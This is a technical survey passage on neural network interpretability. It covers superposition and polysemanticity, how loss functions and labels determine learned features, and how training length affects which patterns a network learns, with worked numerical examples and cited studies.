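This capacity is 1 for a direction at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/3 for each of three directions spread evenly in a plane. The capacities in a layer add up to no more than its number of dimensions. In the researchers' toy model, the most important features get a full dimension and the least important get nothing. A middle group shares dimensions, but only if the kurtosis of the features is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large departures from its average. A yes-or-no feature has a kurtosis of 1 if it is active half the time and about 18 if it is active 5% of the time. The threshold of 3 is specific to this model and its loss, but it shows why rare features are good candidates for sharing dimensions.

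### What interference costs

The price of superposition is that the network confuses some combinations of features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colors. They store red, green and blue in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Green and blue each occupy both units, and the first unit responds to all three colors. A dark red at one third strength is stored as (0.33, 0). So is a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue cancel two thirds of the red. White, with all three at full strength, is stored as (0, 0), the same as black. No readout can distinguish mixtures stored at the same position. If every mixture contains at most two of the three colors, each has its own position.

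A real layer stores many more features at once. Suppose it stores m features in d dimensions, and at most k of them are active on any input. Every other active feature adds its overlap with wᵢ as error to the reading of feature i. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with a random sign. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, so keeping the error below ε requires d to be about k²/ε². For a typical input, the signs are mixed and the overlaps partly cancel. Their sum is about √(k/d), so a d of about k/ε² is enough.

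*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes both estimates precise. It proves that a width of order k² log m is enough for linear readouts that must work for every combination of k features out of m. It also proves that no choice of directions and readouts can do much better, because the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout barely helps in the worst case. A much smaller width, of order k log(m/k), is enough if the readout can instead search for the smallest set of features that fits the activations. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

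Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds that linear readouts need a width of order k log m in the typical case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the ReLU readout when it only has to detect which features are active.

| Readout | Must work for | Sufficient width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | every combination of k features | k² log m |
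| Linear | typical combinations | k log m |
| ReLU with a bias, active or not | every combination (random directions) | k² log m |
| ReLU with a bias, active or not | typical combinations | k log m |
| Search for the sparsest list | every combination | k log(m/k) |

According to Vompa's formula, if 10 of 10,000 features are active, about 1,160 dimensions are enough to read every feature to within 0.5 with 99% probability, assuming random directions and no other noise. With 20 active features, the number of dimensions doubles. But some real features tend to occur together, and their directions may not be random. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions that reinforce each other. This helps when the two occur together, but not when a text is about Christmas in July.

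In every row of the table, m appears only inside a logarithm. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has units, provided that few are active at once. Language models may well do this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on one layer of a commercial model, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. But the researchers chose the number of directions, so it is not a count of the model's features.

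### Does training find these arrangements?

The theorems show what suitable weights could do, but whether gradient descent finds such weights depends on the task. Experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues show how easy it is to misjudge whether it has. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the setup had accidentally mixed the features in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

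Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. The network handled only half of the 100 features when they trained it on squared error. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it handled all of them. Each feature then used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. Here training clearly spread features over many units because units were scarce, but only with an unusual loss.

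The evidence from larger networks is less direct. The average squared overlap between random directions in d dimensions is 1/d, so if interference dominates the loss, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/d as the width d grows. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found almost this pattern in openly available language models, with an exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. But that analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the models' output layer. Loss could also fall with width for other reasons.

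An intervention by Kong and colleagues (2026), also described in the survey, is more informative. They split units into more units with fewer connections each, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On symbolic logic tasks, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where units had been carrying the most features. We would expect this if a shortage of units had been causing harm. Decisive evidence for superposition would require recovering more features from a trained layer than it has dimensions and checking the recovered values against known ones. Toy models allow this because their features are known in advance.

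### Accidents at the start of training

If a shortage of units were the only cause of polysemanticity, polysemantic units should disappear once there are enough units for all features. Jermyn and colleagues (2022) found a trend in this direction in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. As they added units to a small network, more units had a single meaning and the loss fell. Once units outnumbered features, the loss hardly improved, and extra units mostly added to the number with a single meaning. The researchers tentatively suggest that polysemanticity is a way for a model to make do with too few units.

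In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show that one unit can come to represent several features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, every feature has small random connections to every unit, and one of these is the strongest. Some training methods add a penalty on the total size of the activations, which favours sparse activity. Suppose a feature needs activations whose squares add up to 1. Two units at about 0.71 each have a total of 1.42, while a single unit at 1 has a total of 1. Training therefore strengthens the feature's strongest connection and weakens the others. If two features start with their strongest connections to the same unit, that unit may end up representing both.

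Such coincidences are common. If m features each pick one of d units at random, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is

m(m − 1) / (2d)

For 100 features and 100 units, this is about 50 pairs. With 1,000 units, ten times the number of features, it is still about five pairs.

Only some shared units survive training. If both features push the unit's activation in the same direction, one feature can be mistaken for the other, and training to reduce the loss separates them. If they push in opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂, a ReLU readout can distinguish them perfectly as long as they never occur together. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises a mathematical result showing that a constant fraction of the initial collisions produces polysemantic units, even when units outnumber features.

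Whether two features that share a unit by accident continue to share it may depend on the training data. If they never occur together, sharing doesn't increase the error, so nothing in training would separate them. Inputs that contain both features would cause errors, and enough of these inputs might separate the pair. But rare features seldom occur together in real data, so this effect could be weak. An experiment could settle this by varying how often features occur together while keeping the number of units fixed.

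To show that accidents of this kind are at work, researchers would first need a layer with known features and spare dimensions. If accidents cause the sharing, it should fall gradually as the layer's width d grows, roughly in proportion to 1/d, with no sudden change when the number of units equals the number of features. Starting weights that give each feature its own unit should also remove most of the sharing. This mechanism explains why one unit has several meanings better than why one property occupies several units, because the penalty tends to gather each feature onto a single unit.

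### Layers without preferred axes

Two features can occupy the same two units even when there is no shortage and no accident. Suppose one unit's activation equals f₁ and the other's equals f₂. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

u₂ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂

Both units now respond to both features, so each feature is distributed over both units. Yet the two directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), are still at right angles. The next layer can recover f₁ as 0.71(u₁ + u₂) and f₂ as 0.71(u₂ − u₁), even when both features are active. The features don't interfere, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this example to separate superposition from polysemanticity. Superposition depends on the overlaps between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, while polysemanticity depends on the axes along which someone reads the activations.

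If the surrounding network is linear, the original and rotated versions produce the same outputs and therefore have the same loss. Minimizing the loss then doesn't favor either version, so the features will usually end up at some arbitrary angle to the units. Elhage and colleagues give two examples of layers without preferred axes. One is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The other is the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer of the model adds its results.

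A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately changes this. Suppose f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. In the original arrangement the activations are (0, 1), and a ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the rotated arrangement they are (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU turns them into (0, 0.71). The next layer calculates f₁ as 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, although the feature is absent. The original arrangement avoids this error, so there is an incentive during training to align features with units. This fits the finding by Bau and colleagues that rotating a layer of an image network removes most of its concept detectors. Elhage and colleagues stress that the incentive does not guarantee alignment, because superposition can outweigh it.

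The optimiser can make the axes special too. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient, whatever axes one uses to describe them. Adam, a widely used alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and scales that weight's step by them:

w ← w − η · (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

If two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount because it divides each gradient by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves along that axis, just as gradient descent does. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes. This gives individual coordinates a special status even in a linear layer, though the arithmetic does not show that they will acquire readable meanings.

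One can test this explanation directly by looking for a rotation of the layer that makes every unit detect a single feature. Such a rotation exists if the lack of preferred axes is the only reason units are polysemantic, but not if the layer has more features than dimensions.

### Training methods that reward copies

In dropout, the computer sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, which is meant to prevent the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Suppose each unit survives with probability q, and a network stores a feature with value 1 in r separate units. It reads the feature by adding up the surviving copies and dividing by rq, which gives the right answer on average. The expected squared error is

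error = (1 − q) / (rq)

If half of the units survive, the error is 1 for a single copy, 0.25 for four copies and 0.1 for ten, so copying a feature directly lowers the loss. But the copies take up room. A layer with 100 units and four copies of each of 50 features must hold 200 copies, so each unit carries two features on average, even though there are twice as many units as features.

According to Shi and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) discusses redundancy caused by training noise as a rival explanation to superposition, but adopts superposition as its working hypothesis. A natural test is to train the same network with and without dropout. If dropout causes the redundancy, the network trained with it should have more units carrying each feature, and removing any one of those units should do less damage. But Lecomte and colleagues found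 that noise in the units can also preserve accidental sharing, where unrelated features end up in the same unit, so researchers would have to check whether the extra units hold copies of one feature or are only shared by accident.

### How much does each cause contribute?

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a real trained model. Finding polysemantic units does not show how much each contributes, since all four causes can produce them. The success of methods that search for readable directions does not show this either, because, as Barez and colleagues note, such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

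Polysemanticity is hard to measure in language models. A unit that is active on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers may seem to have two meanings when it is only responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that repeated words distort common measures of superposition in this way. In the 12-layer models tested, fewer than 1% of the units in any layer strongly distinguished senses of the same word. Measurements that don't account for repeated words will overstate how many unrelated properties share a unit.

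The causes are hard to separate because most of the tests require a list of the network's features. Researchers have this list for toy models, but for a trained language model they have to estimate the features from the activations, using methods that already assume features are sparse directions.

### Are features the right thing to count?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that a complete list of features exists. They question the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes with is a feature stored as a direction, and that each of these directions has its own simple meaning. A weaker version holds only that networks store some properties as directions.

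One objection is that the same activations can be described by different lists of features. Suppose a six-dimensional layer represents three colors and three shapes. The layer is in superposition if the features are the nine combinations, such as "red circle", but not if they are the six individual colors and shapes. The early simulation by Hinton and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Its 20 middle units were enough if each of the 20 words is a feature, but too few if the features are the 30 elements of meaning.

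The objection has some force, but Elhage and colleagues offer a way to choose between lists. They count "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture, because the same features turn up reliably in different networks. They tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because it refers to a larger network that may not exist.

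Other critics question whether a feature has to be a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) identifies this assumption as its most basic difference from the toy models. ReLU units divide the space of activations into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network is a linear function within each one. The paper proposes describing networks through these regions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities follow curved paths and some concepts need several dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reply that a sum of a few directions can still describe the local structure of such arrangements, which preserves the method but gives up the idea of one direction per concept.

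A further objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a feature anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit rather than explicit. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because it came out ahead in a long search through possible continuations, without any single activation containing the reason. A list of features can therefore fail to explain a whole system. The example is weaker evidence about trained weights, because AlphaZero's search runs outside its neural network, though a network could in principle spread a similar procedure over its layers.

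Even a stored variable may have no simple meaning in terms of the input. A network that repeats a calculation might count the repetitions, and someone who looked only at the texts that activate this counter would probably see no pattern. In other cases, the observer may lack the concept that the variable represents. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics would think that a unit that tracks entropy responds to two unrelated things, the heating of a gas and the mixing of two gases, and would call it polysemantic although it has one exact meaning.

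Defenders of work on features usually fall back on the weaker hypothesis, which has good support. Researchers have read many properties off activations with linear readouts and changed models' behaviour by adding or removing directions. Elhage and colleagues argue that there is also a practical reason to expect directions, since each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum and can therefore pick out a feature stored this way in a single step. Garg and colleagues show that this argument has limits, because a network may store features as directions and still be too narrow for a linear readout to recover them. Superposition requires only the weaker hypothesis. If a specified set of properties has overlapping directions and a readout can recover each of them, those properties are in superposition, whether or not the rest of the network consists of features.

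## How does the loss function decide which patterns are learned?

The loss function largely determines which features a network stores, because gradient descent changes the weights only to lower the loss. Even a pattern that appears in every example may not help lower it.

### Each loss has its own best prediction

Suppose a data set contains four cases with the same input, and their outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 10. A model must make one prediction c for all four. Its average losses are

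squared error: (3c² + (10 − c)²) / 4

absolute error: (3|c| + |10 − c|) / 4

The squared error is lowest at a prediction of c = 2.5, the average of the outcomes, while the absolute error is lowest at c = 0, the median. Neither prediction is wrong, because the two losses measure closeness differently.

More generally, as Freiesleben explains, the loss determines which predictor is best. For squared error, the best predictor gives the average outcome for each input. For the 0–1 loss, which counts every misclassification as one error, it gives the most probable class. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. For this loss, the best predictor gives the probability of each class.

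The loss function affects which features are useful. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 60% probability of showing a leopard and a 40% probability of showing a cheetah, while for a sharper photograph the probabilities are 95% and 5%. Under the 0–1 loss, the best answer for both is "leopard", so a feature that distinguishes the two photographs doesn't lower the loss. The same feature does lower the cross-entropy loss, because the best answers there are the probabilities themselves, which differ between the photographs.

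### A regularity that does not lower the loss

A loss can make a whole input variable worthless. Suppose that

y = x₁ + x₂ε

where ε is random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of x₁ and x₂. The data then contain two regularities. The average of y follows x₁, and the spread of y around that average follows x₂. For any prediction f based on x₁ and x₂,

average squared error = average of (x₁ − f)² + average of x₂²

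The second term does not depend on f, so the best prediction is x₁, and knowing x₂ cannot improve it. Absolute error gives the same result because the median of y is also x₁.

Now let the network predict both a centre m and a spread s, and train it on a likelihood loss, which is lower the more probable the prediction made the actual outcome. For a bell curve this loss is, up to a constant,

log s + (y − m)² / (2s²)

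The loss is lowest at m = x₁ and s = |x₂|. If x₂ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the lowest average loss for a network that ignores x₂ is 1.30, at s² = 5, compared with 1.05 for a network that uses it.

The network that predicted students' mathematics grades was trained with a squared-error loss, which does not reward representing anything that affects only how widely grades scatter. Its hidden layers may still contain such information, because random initial weights pass along some of every input variable. A readout might therefore recover x₂ even if the network never uses it.

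### Same task, different hidden layers

The predictor that minimises a loss is defined only by its output, so two losses can be minimised by nearly the same output and still produce very different hidden layers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed this in an early systematic comparison, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained networks of one design on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using nine losses and training eight networks with each. They then kept the weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on the last hidden layer for new tasks, such as recognising car models.

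They also measured how tightly each class clusters in that layer:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall)

This is 1 if all images of a class share a single position. Five of the nine losses show the pattern:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, fixed weights | Cars, all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
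| Cross-entropy with softened labels | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cross-entropy with a larger penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 0.57 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Cross-entropy on angles only | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Small improvements on ImageNet came with large drops in performance on cars. The hidden layers differ most between networks trained with squared error and those trained with cross-entropy, although the best output under either loss depends only on the class probabilities. The best output therefore cannot explain the difference.

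Class separation is a better explanation. Raising the angle-based loss's temperature setting from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.24 to 0.77. Accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 77.6%. ImageNet's labels distinguish broad kinds of car rather than car models, so a network can discard the differences between models without losing accuracy on ImageNet. The exception among the new tasks was a collection of cat and dog breeds, where slightly more separation did no harm. This fits the explanation, because most of those breeds are also ImageNet classes.

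The networks' layers were similar under all nine losses until about the last third. Retraining all the weights on the new task also removed nearly all of the difference.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is the extreme form of class separation. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists its four properties. The activations of each class converge towards a single point. The class averages spread out at equal angles, which are 120 degrees for three classes. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average. The network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class average.

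Collapse lowers the loss even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. For activations of a given size, one position gives the highest probability, and training moves the activations of every image in the class towards it. The label contains no information about differences within the class, so nothing in the loss keeps these activations apart. Collapse also makes the last layer's weights unusually easy to interpret, since the whole list of weights for "cat" is a template of the average cat, although a single weight in the list still has no meaning of its own.

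In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues found that the more collapsed layers were less useful for classifying new kinds of images (a correlation of −0.60). They were better for detecting that an image belonged to none of the training classes (0.77). Layers also differ in depth, so these correlations do not isolate collapse. A more direct test was to change the loss by adding

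−(α/N) Σᵢ log(distance from image i to its nearest neighbour)

where N is the number of images in a training batch and α sets the strength of the term. It grows without limit as two images' activations approach the same point. With this term, which they applied to earlier layers, the features transferred better.

The labels affect which patterns a network learns as much as the loss formula does. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs but sorted them into between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of 1,000. The activations were organised differently from those of the 1,000-class network, and reducing that network's activations to their main directions did not reproduce the difference. Networks trained with as few as eight classes matched people's judgments of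 object similarity better than the 1,000-class network did. When the classes came from raw pixel values, the networks matched brain responses less well than an untrained network, so coarse labels alone do not produce human-aligned representations.

The researchers took most of their labels from other trained networks, so the labels might have passed on some of what those networks had learned. But a label with eight possible values carries at most three bits per image, and labels based on hand-chosen distinctions gave similar results.

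### Labels, matching views or missing pixels

Networks can also train on images without labels. A contrastive loss is low when the network gives similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops, and different outputs for different images. A reconstruction loss is low when the network accurately restores the original image from a damaged one, such as one with large parts masked.

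A small example shows why these losses select different features. Suppose each image consists of two independent numbers, a background value with variance 9 and an object value with variance 1, and a linear network can keep only one. Augmentation, a random alteration of the image, adds noise with variance 9 to the background value.

With a reconstruction loss, a network that keeps the noisy background recovers half of the background's variance. This leaves an error of 4.5 from the background and 1 from the missing object, for a total of 5.5. Keeping the object instead leaves an error of 9, so the network keeps the background. For a contrastive loss, suppose we scale the output to a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two versions of the same image is then 1 if the network keeps the background and 0 if it keeps the object. The loss penalizes this distance, so the network keeps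 the object.

These results follow from exact solutions for linear networks in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper also proves that a supervised network can learn to ignore irrelevant variation if it has enough labelled data, whatever the augmentations. Without labels, more data cannot make up for badly chosen augmentations. Deep networks behaved similarly in tests. As the researchers corrupted ImageNet photographs more severely, the accuracy of a reconstruction model fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 10.5% for DINO, which is trained to match different views.

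In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) trained the same image network on frames from the same videos for 80,000 updates, changing only the training method. They then froze the weights and trained small readouts for other tasks, including naming objects and estimating how far the camera had turned between frames.

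| Training task | ImageNet accuracy | Camera rotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match different views (DINOv2-style) | 62.2% | 45.2% |
| Predict the activations for hidden regions | 48.3% | 39.0% |
| Predict the pixels of hidden regions | 42.7% | 86.2% |
| Remove noise from pixels | 25.0% | 84.7% |

The second and third rows are the most informative because both tasks hide part of the image, but one predicts activations and the other predicts pixels. Predicting pixels gave somewhat worse object recognition but far better estimates of camera rotation, probably because restoring pixels requires exact positions, which matter less for predicting more abstract activations. The pattern does not extend to video, where a network that predicted activations reached 83.8% on rotation.

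When Englert and Dubbelman added the view-matching loss to pixel reconstruction on video, a single network reached 62.7% on ImageNet and 81.6% on rotation. One network can therefore hold both kinds of information, and a network trained on one loss lacks the other kind largely because its loss did not require it. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) similarly argues that classifiers need not carry low-level detail once they have the abstract information that determines the class. However, Englert and Dubbelman's training budget was small, and reconstruction is known to keep improving with much longer training.

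In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) compared a contrastive network trained without labels with supervised networks trained on the same images. One supervised loss used labels only to avoid pushing images of the same class apart. Another also pulled all images of a class together. After 1,000 passes through the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the network trained with the first loss had a similarity of 0.87 to the one trained without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network trained with the second had a similarity of 0.043. So a loss that uses labels can produce a network much more like one trained without labels than like one trained with another loss on the same labels. The first loss hardly changes the task because, with 200 classes, only about one in 200 of the other images shares an image's class.

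Comparing the weights hid this similarity. In one comparison, the weights of the contrastive network and the closely related supervised network were nearly perpendicular (85.7 degrees apart), even though both networks started from the same values and trained on the same images in the same order. Their activations for a class were only 27.8 degrees apart.

How useful a network's features seem also depends on the readout. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compared released networks on a very small classification task, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a linear readout, a supervised network scored 0.768 and a contrastive image-text network 0.735, while a reconstruction network did not clearly beat chance. With a nonlinear readout, the reconstruction network scored 0.713, but random numbers in place of activations scored 0.689, so the improvement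 is weak evidence that the network's features are useful.

*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that reconstruction models catch up with DINO when researchers retrain all of the models' weights. This shows that reconstruction is a good starting point for learning such features, but it doesn't show that the features were there before retraining.

### A case where theory predicts the filters

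For most networks, nobody can calculate in advance which features a loss will produce. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) makes this calculation for a small convolutional network. The network's first layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, to the image. The network then squares the results, averages them over the image for each filter, and passes the averages through a linear layer.

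This contrastive loss has two parts. The first is lowest when two versions of an image have the same output, and the second is lowest when the outputs of different images vary equally in all directions. The main assumption is that images have the same statistics at every position.

The best filters turn out to be sinusoids, regular stripes of light and dark with a particular width and angle. Any image is a sum of such stripes. Shifting the image moves the stripes without changing their strength, so their strength is a good thing to measure if the augmentation is a shift. The strengths of different stripes are also nearly independent across images. For simple augmentations, one best output is

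yᵢ = (power of stripe pattern i in this image) / (average power of pattern i)

up to an overall scale. The division gives every output the same variance, which minimises the second part of the loss. If the augmentations also add noise, faint patterns become unreliable, and the best network concentrates on stripes of medium width. The theory calculates their weights from the average power of each pattern in the data.

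Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on three photograph collections and six sets of artificial images, and the filters became sinusoids as predicted, whether the networks used ReLUs or squaring. But with the stronger crops and color changes that researchers use in practice, the filters became small, localised patterns. The theory therefore explains a simple case well but does not yet cover the networks people use.

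Even in the simple case, the loss does not determine what each output unit represents. It depends only on the distances between outputs, so a rotation that makes each unit respond to several stripe patterns leaves it unchanged. The filters can remain sinusoids, because the rotation takes place in the last linear layer. With the mildest augmentations, the loss does not even determine which patterns the network measures, since many sets of patterns give an equally low loss.

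### What the loss leaves open

A reconstruction loss constrains the hidden units even less than a contrastive loss does. In the linear networks that Van Assel and colleagues analysed, multiplying the hidden values by any invertible matrix leaves the loss unchanged if the next layer applies the inverse. For example, a network could store a and b, or it could store a + b and b, since the next layer can recover a by subtraction. The loss thus determines which information the hidden layer keeps, but not how the units mix it.

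The loss also does not distinguish between patterns that predict equally well. In the earlier example of the orange basketballs, color and shape give the same error, so what the network learns depends on other influences, such as its design, its initial weights and the optimiser. The loss does not determine predictions for inputs that never occur, either. Freiesleben notes that the best predictor is defined only where the data have some probability.

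A comparison of 64 vision networks suggests that some training objectives constrain what a network learns less than others. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues tested whether networks that represent one set of images similarly also represent another set similarly. Similarity carried over more reliably between networks trained without labels than between supervised ones, and the training objective mattered more than the network's design or size. Perhaps class labels constrain only the features that distinguish the labeled classes, so other features can vary. But the study used existing networks that also differed in their training data, so it cannot isolate the effect of the objective.

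### Penalties that choose between equal solutions

Researchers often add a penalty on the weights to the loss:

weight decay: error + λ Σ w²

sparsity penalty: error + λ Σ |w|

where λ sets the strength. Kornblith and colleagues draw no firm line between such penalties and the loss itself, since training minimises the sum. In plain gradient descent, weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. If the proportion is 0.01%, a weight that does nothing to reduce the error halves about every 7,000 steps. In the example with x₁ and x₂, a squared-error network would therefore gradually lose its connections from x₂. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, treat this shrinkage as separate from the effects of the learning rate and the optimiser.

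The two penalties choose different solutions. Suppose one input variable is x, another is always 2x, and the target is also 2x. A linear model w₁x + w₂(2x) has no error whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Three of the possible solutions are:

| w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If λ is very small, weight decay leads to approximately the last solution, which spreads one relationship over two weights. The sparsity penalty leads to the middle one, which puts the whole relationship on a single weight. So weight decay is another reason a property ends up distributed, at least when several inputs carry the same information. With a larger λ, either penalty also shrinks the weights enough to introduce some error.

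Weight decay rules out lopsided scalings of the weights. Rescaling h₂ tenfold in the small network from the beginning leaves every output unchanged, but raises the sum of squares for the four parameters involved from 7 to about 300. Weight decay cannot determine the direction of the axes in a linear layer, because rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Rotating the weights (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), for example, keeps their sum of squares at 1 but raises the sum of their absolute values from 1 to 1.41. A sparsity penalty on absolute values can therefore favour particular axes even where the rest of the loss is the same for all of them. The penalty is lowest for the axes that give the smallest sum of absolute values, which need not correspond to properties that a person would recognise.

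## How does the length of training change what is learned?

Gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, so a pattern can be missing from a network's weights because training ended too soon. Longer training can also replace one way of solving a task with another, or destroy something the network had learned.

### Why patterns arrive in order

Take a linear model with two uncorrelated input variables and weights that start at zero. For each variable, let s be its average squared value and w* the weight that fits the training data best. If the loss is half the mean squared error, a gradient step of size r changes the weight by

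w ← w + rs(w* − w)

Each step closes a fraction rs of the remaining gap. After t steps, a fraction (1 − rs)ᵗ of the gap is left, so the share the model has learned is

share = 1 − (1 − rs)ᵗ

With r = 0.1, the two variables progress very differently:

| Steps | Strength s = 1 | Strength s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

If training stopped at 50 steps, the second regularity would be almost absent from the weights, although it is just as real as the first. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, generalize this rule to correlated input variables, where each pattern is a weighted combination of those variables.

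The strength s measures how much an input varies, not how much it matters for the prediction. Suppose w* is 1 for the first variable and 10 for the second. Both variables then account for the same amount of variation in the target, but after 50 steps the second still causes 90% of its original error. The strength also depends on units, so recording a length in metres instead of decimetres makes s a hundred times smaller. Rescaling all the inputs to the same variance removes these differences in s.

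Real training starts from random weights rather than zero. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) solves a linear model of this kind and shows that the starting weight fades at the same rate as the target weight grows. In the example, 95% of the weak variable's starting weight would remain after 50 steps, so its weight would mostly reflect the random start.

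### When stopping early helps

Early stopping means ending training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. It can help because weak patterns are also the ones that noise distorts most. Suppose both true weights are 1 and there are 100 training examples with noise of variance 1. The best-fitting weight then typically misses the true one by √(1/(100s)), which is 0.1 for the strong variable and 1 for the weak one. If the model has learned a share c of the weak weight, its average squared error is

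(1 − c)² + c²

The first term comes from what the model hasn't learned yet, and the second from the noise it has learned. The sum is lowest at c = 0.5, after about 690 steps, where it is half as large as at either extreme. Early stopping improves the predictions here, but it leaves the weak weight at half its true value on average, so the weight understates the strength of the relationship.

Held-out loss can also be a misleading signal for when to stop training. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on small pictures of digits and clothes. In the larger networks, the average held-out loss often rose while accuracy held steady or improved. The average rose because the losses on a small minority of examples, largely the same ones throughout training, became extremely high.

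For example, suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on 99 examples and 0.1 on one. With more training, these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.000001. The average cross-entropy rises from 0.127 to 0.148, although accuracy is still 99% and the network has improved on 99 of the 100 examples. Stopping training at the lowest average loss would miss that improvement.

### Depth makes the order sharper

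In a one-layer linear model, inputs with equal variance would make the network learn all patterns at the same speed. A second layer brings the order back, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed for networks without a nonlinearity. Here s stands for how strongly an input pattern correlates with an output pattern. The signal for each pattern passes through a connection a in the first layer and b in the second, so its total effect is u = ab. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so neither changes much while both are tiny. If they start equal, then

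rate of change of u = 2ru(s − u)

Progress is therefore slow at first, then fast, and slow again as u approaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

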